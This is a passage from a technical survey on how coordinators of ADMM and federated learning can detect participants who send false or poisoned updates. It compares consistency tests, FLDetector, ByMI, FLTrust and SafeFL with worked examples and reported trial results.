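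Alkhraijah and colleagues describe their condition as suitable for non-convex problems as long as the participants solve their local problems to global optimality. The participant in this example does so and still fails. They make a mistake in one step of their derivation. The local problem has zero slope at the answer, so a simpler function, the objective plus a straight line, also has zero slope there. They then treat the answer as the minimum of that simpler function. This is correct if the objective is convex, but in this example the answer is the simpler function's maximum.

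The derivation works for any objective if the quadratic term stays in. Write the local problem as

$$\varphi_k(x) = f(x) + y^k\cdot x + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x - z^k\|^2.$$

The answer $x^{k+1}$ minimises $\varphi_k$, and the previous answer $x^k$ minimises $\varphi_{k-1}$, so

$$\varphi_k(x^{k+1}) \le \varphi_k(x^k), \qquad \varphi_{k-1}(x^k) \le \varphi_{k-1}(x^{k+1}).$$

Adding these cancels the private values of $f$ and the squares of the answers, and leaves

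$$\big(y^k - y^{k-1} - \rho(z^k - z^{k-1})\big)\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k) \le 0.$$

Since $y^k - y^{k-1} = \rho(x^k - z^k)$, this becomes

$$(x^k - 2z^k + z^{k-1})\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k) \le 0.$$

The corrected condition differs from the published one only in that the first bracket contains the old answer instead of the new one. This lowers the left-hand side by the squared length of the step. The published condition requires the claimed objective to have an average curvature of at least 0 between the two answers, while the corrected one allows anything down to $-\rho$.

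The corrected test therefore catches less. The published test caught the participant that was honest for three rounds and then sent 4. The corrected formula gives $(2 - 3.5 + 1.5)\times 2 = 0$, so the participant passes. This is because the local problem happened to be the same in rounds 3 and 4, and a non-convex objective could have made 2 and 4 equally good solutions to it. The participant that added random noise also passes, because its estimated curvature was −0.85 and $\rho$ was 1. With a quadratic objective in one variable, noise fails the corrected test only if it reverses the direction the honest answer would have moved.

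A coordinator could recover some of the lost ground if it knew that honest objectives never curve downwards by more than some amount $w$. It could then require

$$(x^{k+1} - 2z^k + z^{k-1})\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k) \le \frac{w}{\rho}\,\|x^{k+1}-x^k\|^2,$$

which is the published condition for $w = 0$ and the corrected one for $w = \rho$. With a penalty parameter as large as PISA's theory requires, $w$ is at most $\rho/8$. The right-hand side for the switch to 4 would then be 0.5 and the left-hand side 4, so the coordinator would catch it. Munsing and Moura's matrix test can be loosened in the same way, by accepting eigenvalues down to $-w$. But nobody knows $w$ for a large network in advance, and a large penalty parameter slows training down.

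### Exact local solutions

All these inequalities assume that each participant solves its local problem exactly, but participants in neural network training do not come close. In Co-VLA, they take 100 gradient steps per round with a penalty parameter of 0.0001. At an exact solution, the pull towards the consensus value balances the slope of the loss. If the dual variable is zero and the slope is only 0.01, the two balance at a distance of 100 from the consensus value, and 100 small steps do not get nearly that far.

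An honest participant that doesn't fully solve its local problem can look like a cheater even when the objective is convex. Suppose all three participants in the original example are honest, but each takes only one gradient step of size 0.1 per round on its local problem, starting from its previous answer. The third participant sends 0.4, 0.72 and 0.96, and the consensus value is 0.2 after round 1 and 0.38 after round 2. In round 3 the corrected formula gives $(0.72 - 0.76 + 0.2)\times 0.24 \approx 0.04$. This is positive, so the participant fails even the more lenient test. The coordinator infers a slope of −1.12 at 0.96, but the true slope there is −3.04. The difference is the slope of the participant's local problem at 0.96, which would be zero if the participant had solved that problem fully.

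One repair is to limit that leftover slope. In the algorithm of *Federated Learning-Assisted Optimization of Mobile Transmission with Digital Twins* (2026), a participant stops once no component of it exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which shrinks from round to round, and sends a tolerance value along with its answer. For convex objectives, a coordinator could then relax the curvature check to

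$$(g^{k+1} - g^k)\cdot(x^{k+1}-x^k) \ge -(\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_{k+1})\,\|x^{k+1}-x^k\|_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute changes in the answer. It cannot verify that the participant met the tolerance, but a participant that cheats within it has less room in every round. The price is many more local steps.

This is not enough for the corrected inequality, which needs the answer to be close to the global minimum. Alkhraijah and colleagues suggest adding a known bound on the shortfall to the test's tolerance. If each answer is within $\tau$ of the lowest possible value of its local problem, the left-hand side of the corrected inequality can be as high as $2\tau/\rho$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and Co-VLA's penalty parameter, that is 200, and a test with that much added tolerance would miss almost anything. A much larger penalty parameter would shrink this allowance and also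 make the local problem convex, so that gradient steps could find its solution.

PISA suggests another way out. In its simplest form, without the matrices that rescale the gradient, a participant's answer is

$$x = z - \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,(y + g),$$

where $g$ is its gradient at the consensus value $z$. The usual formula for the implied gradient, $-y - \rho(x - z)$, then returns exactly $g$. The coordinator only has to remember that this is the slope at $z$ and not at $x$. Federated averaging allows the same calculation if each participant takes a single step, because the update divided by the step size is the gradient. With several local steps, the update adds up gradients from different points along the way. For quadratic losses and small steps, these sums still fit one convex function, but for a network they generally don't fit any.

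Such gradients are easier to interpret than unfinished solutions, but they reveal nothing about what the participant minimises. Without convexity, the coordinator can only check that they do not change too fast. If honest gradients change at a rate of at most $L$, two reports must satisfy

$$\|g' - g\| \le L\,\|z' - z\|.$$

This can expose an abrupt switch. Suppose the third participant reports its honest gradient when the consensus value $z$ is 1.75, but pretends that its $m$ is 10 when $z$ reaches 1.875. Its reported gradient moves from −2.25 to −8.125, a change 47 times as large as the change in $z$. Its honest gradient would have changed by the same amount as $z$. If the participant had claimed 10 from the start, its reported gradient would also have changed by the same amount as $z$ throughout.

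Unequal effort also affects the influence test, because an aggregator that stops its calculation early probably changes its rivals' schedules less. A coordinator could reduce this problem by requiring the same number of steps from everyone.

### Sampling noise

A participant normally estimates its gradient from a small batch of examples. Suppose the curvature in the direction of movement is 1 and the consensus value moves by 0.01 between two rounds, so the true slope rises by 0.01. If the slope for single examples has a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two independent batch averages then has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt2 \approx 0.14$, 14 times the rise the coordinator is looking for. If the noise is roughly normal, an honest participant with a convex loss fails the check about 47% of the time, because its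 measured slope falls instead of rising.

For the rise to be three times the noise, the batch size $B$ must satisfy

$$\sqrt{2/B} = \frac{0.01}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = 180{,}000.$$

The participant would need that many examples in each of the two rounds. The coordinator could instead keep the batches of 100 and set the threshold three standard deviations below the honest average, so that it wrongly flags only about one check in 700. But it would then have to accept an apparent curvature as low as −41, which would let a participant lie substantially without being flagged.

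Participants with little data can avoid the noise by computing the gradient on all of it, which is exact because their objective is the loss on the data they hold. *FedPD* allows both full and sampled gradients. A phone with a few hundred examples could compute a full gradient every round, but a company with billions of words of text could not. Computing the gradients at the old and new consensus values on the same batch takes less computation than a full gradient, and most of the noise cancels in the difference. This requires two gradients per batch instead of one, and the coordinator has to trust that the participant didn't pick a batch that suited it.

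PISA's convergence proof assumes worst-case gradient noise. It requires the starting penalty to be at least 512 times the square of the largest difference, within a bounded region, between the gradients of any two batches of a participant's data. This guarantees convergence for every possible sequence of batches, but the gradients a coordinator would test are just as noisy.

### Model size

The smallest GPT-2 model that Zhou and colleagues trained has 125 million parameters. Munsing and Moura's curvature matrix for this model would have about 16 quadrillion entries, and the coordinator would need 125 million rounds to collect enough points to estimate it.

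The coordinator can still test the directions in which the participant moved. After 100 steps, it can build a 100 by 100 table whose entry $(i,j)$ is the dot product of step $i$ with the change in gradient over step $j$. If the objective is a convex quadratic, this table is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Computing the 10,000 dot products is feasible, but the test covers at most 100 of the 125 million dimensions. Solutions consistency needs only a few vectors from recent rounds, so model size doesn't prevent its use.

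Many developers adapt large models by training small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters, as in some of Li and colleagues' robot experiments. This method makes the curvature matrix smaller, but the objective does not become convex, because the add-on is a product of two matrices, $BA$, which gives the objective the same kind of downward curvature as in the two-parameter network above.

### Absent participants and new data

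Solutions consistency compares two successive answers, but in federated averaging a random fraction of the participants takes part in each round. This is easy to repair. Let a participant answer $x_r$ after receiving $z_r$ with dual variable $y_r$, and later answer $x_s$ after receiving $z_s$ with dual variable $y_s$. The same derivation as before gives

$$\big(\rho(z_s - z_r) - (y_s - y_r)\big)\cdot(x_s - x_r) \ge 0,$$

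however many rounds lie between. The coordinator has to store the participant's dual variable and last answer in the meantime. If it picks 1% of the participants in each of 1,500 rounds, each takes part about 15 times, which gives roughly 105 pairs to check. A participant that appears only once cannot be checked at all.

Slow participants create a similar problem. *Windowed and Quantized Group-Based ADMM* describes methods in which the coordinator proceeds with the answers that have arrived, as long as no answer is later than a set limit. A late answer was computed from an older consensus value, so the coordinator needs a record of which one.

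Absences are manageable because the participant's objective stays the same, but new data changes it. If the third participant in the running example collects more records after round 3 and its $m$ rises from 4 to 5, its next honest answer is 2.5 instead of 2. The published formula gives $(2.5 - 3.5 + 1.5)\times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the coordinator flags the participant. The coordinator cannot distinguish this change from a lie that begins in round 4 by looking at the messages. It could require everyone to keep the same data until the run ends, but robots and phones collect data all the time, and they are often trained together in order to use that data. If participants were allowed to announce a change and start a new record, liars could do so too.

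### A separate part for each participant

The influence test needs every participant to have its own part of the solution, as each aggregator has its own charging schedule. In a shared model, all participants propose values for the same parameters. The entry $d_{ij}$ then reduces to the distance between participant $i$'s model and participant $j$'s model from the previous round, which measures how different the models are rather than how one participant influences the other.

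Honest participants with unequal data can differ a great deal. Li and colleagues trained ten robot models, each on its own task, and found that a model which fitted its own task well could have a much higher loss on the others. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) describes a detector that compares participants' updates over time. The detector ignores a suspect for a set number of rounds and readmits it if it behaves normally again. But it explicitly assumes that all the private datasets have the same distribution, and therefore that any participant who stands out is malicious.

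*Robust Decentralized Learning Using ADMM with Unreliable Agents* (2017) comes closer to the tests for ADMM. Each participant adds up the differences between a neighbour's values and its own over all rounds so far, and labels the neighbour unreliable if the sum exceeds the highest value possible in an error-free run. Such a limit can exist in ADMM because honest participants converge. In the running example, the first and third participants' answers differ by 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which adds up to 4. With the false objective $m = 10$, the differences add up to 10. A limit between 4 and 10 would expose the lie, but it would also exclude an honest participant whose $m$ really was 10.

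The same idea fails under federated averaging, where the honest first and third participants return models that differ by 2 in every round. The sum of these differences reaches 100 after 50 rounds and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Some networks have private parameters, such as a final layer that each participant trains for itself. But other participants normally propose no values for that layer, so again there is no influence for the coordinator to measure.

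### A final point to compare with

Convergence consistency is the only test that uses the run's final point. In neural network training, even a run with only honest participants can move away from its final point, because the loss is not convex.

The final point is also less informative. In the two-parameter network, every pair with $ab = 1$ is a minimum. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ compute the same function, although they lie more than 1 apart. A second honest run with a different starting point or different batches could end at another minimum, so a coordinator that repeated the whole training could not conclude much from a difference in parameters. Many training runs also stop before reaching a minimum because the budget runs out. Li and colleagues, for example, compared their method with others after a fixed 1,500 rounds.

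The other tests use only messages sent during the run, so the existence of many minima does not affect them in this way. The corrected inequality allows for an objective with several minima, as the switch from 2 to 4 showed.

### Could the augmented Lagrangian serve as a test?

Convergence proofs without convexity need another quantity that falls from round to round. PISA's proof uses the augmented Lagrangian, which for consensus ADMM is

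$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( f_i(x_i) + y_i\cdot(x_i - z) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x_i - z\|^2 \Big).$$

Zhou and colleagues add two correction terms and prove that the total falls in every round, by an amount that depends on how far the participants and the consensus value moved. The result holds for every choice of batches, not just on average. This looks like a possible test because a rise in the total would mean either that somebody had not followed the algorithm or that the penalty parameter was too small for the theorem to apply.

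However, $\mathcal{L}$ contains the participants' private losses, which the coordinator knows only if they report them.

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.5 | 4.375 | 4.09 |
| False objective $m = 10$, reporting the claimed loss | 34 | 29.5 | 28.375 |
| False objective $m = 10$, reporting the true loss | 22 | 14.5 | 11.875 |

It falls in all three cases, even when the strategic participant carelessly reports its true loss. If it did rise, the coordinator would not know which participant had caused the rise.

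Checking each participant separately is stricter. The two inequalities that led to the corrected condition limit how much a participant's loss can change between its answers. For the participant that pretends $m = 10$, the loss must rise by between 2.375 and 2.875 from round 1 to round 2. Its true loss falls by 0.375, so reporting that would expose it, but its claimed loss rises by 2.625, which is within the limits. Whenever two answers satisfy the corrected inequality, there are losses that fit both limits, so checking the losses adds nothing if the participant can make them up. The check would be useful if the coordinator could itself measure the loss, as it can on assigned data.

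*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) uses a simpler test, which looks for unusual trends in reported losses. In its experiment, all participants' losses were stable during a warm-up phase, and spikes appeared once the malicious participant began to manipulate its reports. The server then gave that participant less weight for several rounds. Like the tests for ADMM, this test detects only a change of behaviour.

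### The tests against the assumptions

In the table, "fails" means that network training violates an assumption of the test and none of the repairs above restores it. FLDetector and other detectors designed for federated learning avoid some of these problems by predicting updates instead of testing for convexity.

| Assumption | Influence test | Curvature matrix | Solutions consistency | Corrected inequality | Convergence consistency |
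|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex objectives | not needed | repairable with a known limit on downward curvature | fails without such a limit | not needed | fails |
| Exact local solutions | repairable by prescribing equal effort | repairable with many local steps | repairable with many local steps | repairable only with a large $\rho$ as well | fails |
| Gradients without noise | repairable with full gradients | repairable with full gradients | repairable with full gradients | repairable with full gradients | repairable with full gradients |
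| Few parameters | not needed | repairable for directions already visited | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Participants always present | needed in the first two rounds | repairable with stored dual variables | repairable with stored dual variables | repairable with stored dual variables | fails |
| Unchanging data | needed in the first two rounds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| A separate part for each participant | fails | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
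| A meaningful final point | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | fails |

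## Federated learning detectors that work on the same principles

Federated learning researchers have built their own detectors, apparently without drawing on the work in power systems. Some compare each participant's successive updates, as the consistency tests do, and others compare participants with one another, as the influence test does. None requires dual variables, a penalty parameter or convex losses, so a coordinator can use them in ordinary neural network training. But researchers designed them mostly to catch hostile attackers rather than participants seeking a modest gain. The detectors can also flag many honest participants when the data is unequal.

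### Predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, describe the closest relative of the consistency tests. An honest participant with fixed data changes its gradient only because the shared model has changed. If $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $g_i^t$ is participant $i$'s gradient there, then

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H_i^t$ is the participant's curvature matrix, averaged along the straight line between the two models. This holds for any smooth loss, convex or not. The coordinator does not know $H_i^t$, so it uses a single estimate $\hat H^t$ for everybody and predicts

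$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The detector measures the distance between each participant's predicted gradient and the gradient that participant sends, then divides it by the sum of these distances over all participants. A participant's suspicion score is the average of this share over the last ten rounds.

The coordinator then applies the Gap statistic, a standard method for deciding how many clusters a set of numbers contains. If the scores form one cluster, it accuses nobody. If they form more than one, it splits the participants into two groups by score, labels the higher-scoring group dishonest, removes it and restarts training. Zhang and colleagues begin these checks in round 50 because they found the first few dozen rounds unstable.

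The curvature estimate comes from L-BFGS, a common shortcut in numerical optimisation. The largest network in the FLDetector experiments, ResNet-20, has about 270,000 parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have 73 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building this matrix by storing only the last ten changes in the shared model and the ten matching changes in the combined update, a total of 5.4 million numbers. It starts by assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, then corrects this guess in the directions the model recently moved. It outputs the estimated matrix multiplied by the latest change in the model, a single vector that is all the prediction needs.

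Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that each participant computes one gradient per round on all its data. This avoids sampling noise and multiple local steps, both of which would make honest updates harder to predict.

### What the prediction can catch

Suppose the three participants in the running example send the coordinator their gradients, $x - m_i$. The shared estimate is the curvature of the average gradient. The table gives the prediction errors when the shared model moves by 1.

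| Third participant | Its curvature | Shared estimate | Error for each of the others | Error for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $m = 4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims $m = 10$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplies its gradient by 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverses its gradient | −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The coordinator perfectly predicts the gradients of the false objective with $m = 10$, so FLDetector misses it, as the consistency tests do. If the participant switched $m$ from 4 to 10 during the run, its gradient would jump by 6, and this one prediction error would raise its score for ten rounds.

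FLDetector can catch an amplified gradient, which the consistency tests cannot. The third participant's error is twice that of the others, so the clustering would single it out. But an honest participant with the objective $2(x-4)^2$ would send the same gradients and receive the same score. Because the curvature estimate is shared, FLDetector compares participants with each other and penalises those that differ.

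Zhang and colleagues prove that honest participants have lower expected scores than dishonest ones under restrictive conditions: all data comes from one distribution, the steps are small, and the dishonest participants reverse their gradients in every round. But their proof assumes the previous round's report was honest, so it covers only the round in which a participant starts to reverse its gradient, not later rounds. The conclusion may still be true. For identical quadratic losses and a fraction $q$ of reversers, the errors are proportional to $2q$ for honest participants and $2(1-q)$ for reversers, so reversers have larger errors as long as they are a minority.

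### Trials against saboteurs and backdoors

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector with 28% of the participants dishonest, using three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave about half the images of each class to one group of participants and the rest to the other groups. In FEMNIST, each participant held one person's handwriting. The networks for handwriting had at most a few tens of thousands of parameters.

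One attack aimed to ruin the model. The other three planted a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain small pattern. The ranges below cover all four attacks. "Median" means the server combined the updates by taking the median of each parameter, a form of robust averaging.

| Images | Participants | Averaging | Dishonest participants missed | Honest participants flagged |
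|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | ordinary | 0–11% | 0–22% |
| MNIST | 100 | median | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST | 300 | ordinary | 0% | 0–20% |
| FEMNIST | 300 | median | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | ordinary | 0–36% | 10–14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | median | 0–7% | 0–15% |

At a false-alarm rate of 22% on MNIST, the server excluded about 16 of the 72 honest participants. Missing even a few dishonest participants can matter under ordinary averaging. In two of the MNIST attacks, FLDetector missed about three of the 28 dishonest participants, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after the server removed the rest.

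Participants who plant a backdoor, like strategic ones, want the training to finish and the model to work well otherwise. But in one of these attacks they multiplied their updates by 100, which is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler detector based only on the size of each update. Against this attack on MNIST, with ordinary averaging, it classified 97% of participants correctly, compared with 81% for FLDetector. High detection rates against such attacks are therefore weak evidence that prediction is useful.

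A better test is a quieter backdoor attack, in which the dishonest participants keep their updates within a range that looks normal. In the same MNIST setting, FLDetector classified every participant correctly, while the size-only detector misclassified them all. But on CIFAR-10 with ordinary averaging, FLDetector missed 36% of the dishonest participants.

Attackers who know the method can make detection less accurate by moving their updates closer to the predictions. In the trial of this strategy, however, the backdoor rarely worked, because the altered updates had less effect. This trade-off protects the model well against someone who needs a large effect, but less well against a strategic participant, who might be content with a small one.

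The scores also follow current behaviour closely. When attackers misbehaved for 50 rounds and then behaved honestly for 50, their scores rose quickly and later fell back to about the level of honest participants.

### A separate curvature estimate for each participant

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses nearly the same detector but estimates each participant's curvature from its own past updates, which removes the penalty for having a steeper objective. In the running example, the estimate for an honest participant with the objective $2(x-4)^2$ would be 4, and the prediction would be exact. The same change prevents the detector from catching steady amplification, so a participant that multiplied its gradient by 4 from the start would also pass.

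It also needs far more memory, because the server stores a history for every participant. For 40 participants, Shaaban and colleagues report 180 megabytes for their MNIST network and 500 megabytes for a larger one. The size of the participants' messages suggests that these networks had only about 60,000 and 190,000 parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, storing ten changes from each of 40 participants would take 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per number.

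The experiments have 40 to 300 participants, 5% to 45% of them dishonest, and use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Shaaban and colleagues split the classes among participants at random, and the split is mostly only mildly uneven. In their attack, the dishonest participants coordinate to make their updates look like honest ones.

After attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the server used the detector and a model-repair procedure. Accuracy returned to between 88% and 93% on MNIST and between 77% and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the share of dishonest participants and the round. These results are encouraging for recovery from sabotage, but Shaaban and colleagues do not report how many dishonest participants the detector caught or how many honest ones it flagged. High accuracy does not rule out false alarms, because if many participants hold similar images,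 the server could exclude many honest ones without making the model much worse.

### Comparing participants with one another

MUD-HoG, a detector from 2022, also keeps a history of each participant's updates, but it uses the histories to compare participants. According to Shaaban and colleagues, it measures how much a participant's gradients differ from the median in direction and distance. It does poorly against coordinated cheats. When 10% of the participants were dishonest, the accuracy of a model protected by MUD-HoG fell from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10%, no better than guessing, on CIFAR-10. When 45% were dishonest on MNIST, more than 84% of them escaped detection in a run where the attack began in round 10.

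One weakness is the median, which a coordinated group can move. The influence test fails in the same way when two of three aggregators cheat together. On Fashion-MNIST, with 10% dishonest participants, accuracy stayed below 35% under a single organiser but recovered to nearly 75% with three independent organisers. These attackers mainly wanted to ruin the model. Competing firms that each seek a small advantage would probably push the model in different directions and move the median less, but each would also stand out less.

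*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes a more statistical approach to networks without a server. Its method, here called ByMI, sets aside part of each participant's data for detection. Training begins with an existing robust algorithm that brings the honest participants' models close together, because even two participants with the same data would have different gradients if their models were far apart.

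Each participant then splits its reserved data at random into two halves, computes a gradient on each, and sends both gradients to its neighbours along with its current model. The neighbours use them to calculate a score for the sender. If the score reaches a threshold, they stop accepting its messages, and training continues on the remaining connections.

Two halves are more useful than one because comparing them helps separate a real difference in data from noise. Suppose a participant measures how far each neighbour's two gradients differ from a typical gradient, and multiplies the two differences. For a neighbour with ordinary data, the differences are mostly noise, so the product is as likely to be positive as negative. Differences of 0.3 and −0.2, for example, give −0.06. A neighbour with different data will differ in the same direction on both halves, for example by 2.1 and 1.9, which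 gives 3.99.

The participant can then use the negative scores to measure the noise. Suppose that ten neighbours score above 1 and one scores below −1. Since noise is equally likely to produce either sign, about one of the ten high scores is probably noise too. The participant can raise the threshold until this estimated share of false accusations is low enough. It does not need to know how the noise is distributed, which is hard to determine for a model with many parameters.

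ByMI controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged participants who are honest. This differs from the false-alarm rate, the share of honest participants who are flagged. If 90 of 100 participants are honest and a detector flags ten, one of them wrongly, 10% of its flags are wrong but only 1.1% of the honest participants are flagged. If everyone is honest, every flag is wrong, so controlling the false discovery rate means rarely flagging anyone.

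Zhang, Qian and colleagues prove that ByMI controls this rate and with high probability finds all the Byzantine participants. They also prove that training afterwards converges as fast as it would in a network without them, up to a constant factor. Their experiments support both results. The method assumes that fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

When participants' data differ, the assumption that matters more is that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. Any participant whose data comes from a different distribution is Byzantine by definition. An honest hospital with unusual patients would therefore count as Byzantine, and flagging it would count as a correct detection, so the guarantee against false discoveries would not protect it.

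### False alarms when nobody cheats

The FLDetector trials reported detection rates only for runs under attack. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, also measured how detectors behave when every participant is honest. They were comparing these detectors with their own, SafeFL, which tests updates on reference data that the server generates. They used five image datasets and 100 to 400 participants, with networks no larger than ResNet-20. For most of the datasets, they divided the classes as in the FLDetector trials.

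When nobody was cheating, FLDetector still flagged between 32% and 48% of the participants. FLAME, which groups participants by the similarity of their updates, flagged between 35% and 44%. Some other detectors did much better, such as DeepSight, which flagged at most 8%.

The table below shows FLDetector's results on CIFAR-10. In the runs with an attack, 30% of the participants were dishonest. The paper's figures for missed cheats and false alarms match its accuracy figures only if the two column headings are swapped, so the headings are swapped here.

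| Attack | Correctly classified | Honest participants flagged | Dishonest participants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | – |
| Sabotage | 96% | 5% | 2% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor split among participants | 89% | 9% | 15% |
| Sabotage and split backdoor | 87% | 4% | 33% |
| Both kinds of backdoor | 69% | 30% | 34% |
| Adaptive sabotage | 85% | 13% | 20% |

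A detector that never flagged anyone would be 70% accurate in every row with an attack. FLDetector is slightly less accurate than this when both kinds of backdoor are present.

FLDetector flags more honest participants when there are no cheats than when there are many, probably partly because of its clustering step. Before counting clusters, the algorithm rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If an attacker has a very high score, the honest participants end up close together near 0. If everyone is honest, the small differences between their scores are stretched across the whole range, and the algorithm can mistake the participants for two groups.

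A strategic participant that made small changes to its updates would hardly affect this range. The first row of the table may therefore be the best guide to how FLDetector would perform against it. The server might flag a third of the honest participants, and the strategic participant would be about as likely to be flagged as any of them.

Differences in training may also have made FLDetector look worse than in the original trials. On CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues started with a step size of 0.15, compared with 0.001 in the FLDetector paper, which probably moved the model further between rounds and made the curvature estimate less accurate. Their participants also computed gradients on batches of 64 images or fewer, which adds noise to the prediction errors.

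One version of SafeFL flags every participant whose loss on the reference data is above the median. When everyone is honest, its accuracy should therefore be about 50%, but the paper reports 92% to 99%. Dou and colleagues may have calculated this detector's accuracy differently, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on small differences between the methods in this comparison.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector often fails to detect dishonest participants accurately and attributes this to unequal data.

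Dou and colleagues tested more unequal data by giving each participant images from only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FLDetector's accuracy fell for five of the six attacks. It dropped from 89% to 72% for the split backdoor and from 85% to 74% for adaptive sabotage, leaving both only slightly above the accuracy of accusing nobody. A second experiment varied the inequality on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9, but its results are hard to interpret because the paper defines 0.1 as identical data when there are ten classes, then later describes the same setting as extreme inequality.

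All the detection rates above come from image classifiers, the largest of which is a tiny fraction of the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 125 million parameters. The FLDetector paper leaves text to future work. Sampling noise might make language model updates harder to predict, but these trials do not provide evidence either way. None of the trials included a participant that exaggerated its gradient by a modest factor to make the model fit its own data better.

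### Why rare data looks suspicious

FLDetector uses one curvature estimate for all participants, which fits those with typical data best. Suppose 99 participants have losses with curvature 1 and one has a loss with curvature 4. The average is 1.03, so when the model moves by 1, the prediction error is 0.03 for each of the 99 and 2.97 for the other. If half of the participants had curvature 4, the average would be 2.5 and everyone's error would be 1.5. An honest participant with curvature 4 therefore looks suspicious in the first case but not in the second, only because fewer participants share its curvature.

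A separate curvature estimate for each participant removes this effect, but participants with rare data can still get higher suspicion scores. As training goes on, gradients shrink on common data, which the shared model fits better, but stay large on rare data, which it still fits poorly. Both FLDetector and the detector in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* measure prediction error as an absolute distance, so the same percentage error adds more to the score when the gradient is large. The coordinator could divide each error by the size of the participant's own gradient, but then a participant could enlarge its updates without raising its score.

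Tests that compare participants directly have the same bias. They use the majority, or the median participant, as the standard of honesty. A hospital with unusual patients is far from that standard in every round, so more rounds of data make the case against it look stronger. A strategic participant with ordinary data can stay closer to the majority while it cheats.

Excluding a participant with rare data can also make the problem worse, because the model stops learning from that data and the participant's gradients will be even more unusual if the server lets it back in. Dou and colleagues reduce this harm by ignoring suspects only for the current round, partly to avoid permanently excluding honest participants. FLDetector removes suspects and restarts the training.

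Accuracy on a common test set is the usual measure of success, but it can hide the damage. If a server excluded every participant that held images of one CIFAR-10 class, the model would never learn to recognise that class. The ten classes are equally common in the test set, so the model could still score up to 90%.

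## Checking an update when the best model is unknown

The tests so far check a participant's messages against its own earlier ones or against what the others send. A coordinator that knew the best model could check whether each update leads towards it, but it would have no need for training. A coordinator that doesn't know the best model may still have some information from outside the messages, such as a small dataset that it trusts. If it assigned the training data, it has much more information and can work out what an honest participant would have sent.

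### A small trusted dataset

In FLTrust, a 2020 method, the server trains on a small dataset of its own alongside the participants. As Dou and colleagues describe it, the server accepts a participant whose model moves in broadly the same direction as the server's own.

This can stop a consistent lie. Suppose the three participants in the running example train by gradient steps, the shared model is a single number $w$, and the server's data has a mean of 2. The server then accepts only updates that move $w$ in the direction of 2. A participant that claims $m = 10$ can bring the model up to 2 faster, but cannot hold it at 4.

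However, the server's data now decides the result. If that data had a mean of 3, the model would stay near 3, even though the honest optimum is 2. Whoever picks the trusted data can therefore shift the result, as the strategic participant wanted to.

Participants have more influence over a network with many parameters, because the server compares updates along only one direction. If the server's own update is (1, 0), then (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree with it equally well, and both pass. The participants' data determines how the second parameter changes, but a strategic participant can also send a false value for it.

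Dou and colleagues object that a server can hardly obtain representative data when participants' records never leave their devices. In their trials, FLTrust flagged between 11% and 25% of participants when nobody was cheating. When 30% were dishonest, it classified between 71% and 92% of participants correctly across five attacks, compared with the 70% it would have got right by accusing nobody.

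Their own method, SafeFL, needs no real data on the server. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the participants' models into clusters, averages only the largest cluster, and stores the resulting shared model. It then searches for 100 artificial examples on which 15 steps of training turn one stored model into a close match for the model stored 15 rounds later. From then on, it measures the loss of each participant's model on these examples. The more accurate of its two versions clusters the models by loss and accepts the largest cluster. This version classified at least 98% of participants correctly when everyone was honest, and at least 94% under sabotage, two backdoor attacks, and a mixture of sabotage and backdoor.

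The artificial examples still represent the interests of the largest cluster in the opening rounds. If most participants were firms with the same commercial bias, the examples would encode that bias, and the server generates them only once.

In *DeRelayL* (2026), a blockchain design for training a model in relay, some of the participants who maintain the blockchain supply reference test data that everyone can inspect. Anyone who finds the data unsatisfactory can fork the chain, continuing separately from the shared history. Public inspection exposes a biased test set, but forking does not settle honest disagreements about what the model should learn, because the two sides would train different models.

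### Recomputing assigned work

If the coordinator assigned the data, the third participant can no longer pretend that its $m$ is 10, because anyone who has the records can repeat its calculation. But recomputing every update takes as much work as the training itself.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts a technique called refereed delegation, which spares the coordinator most of this work. The coordinator gives the same task to at least two participants and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the coordinator, finds the first operation on which they differ and recomputes no more than that operation.

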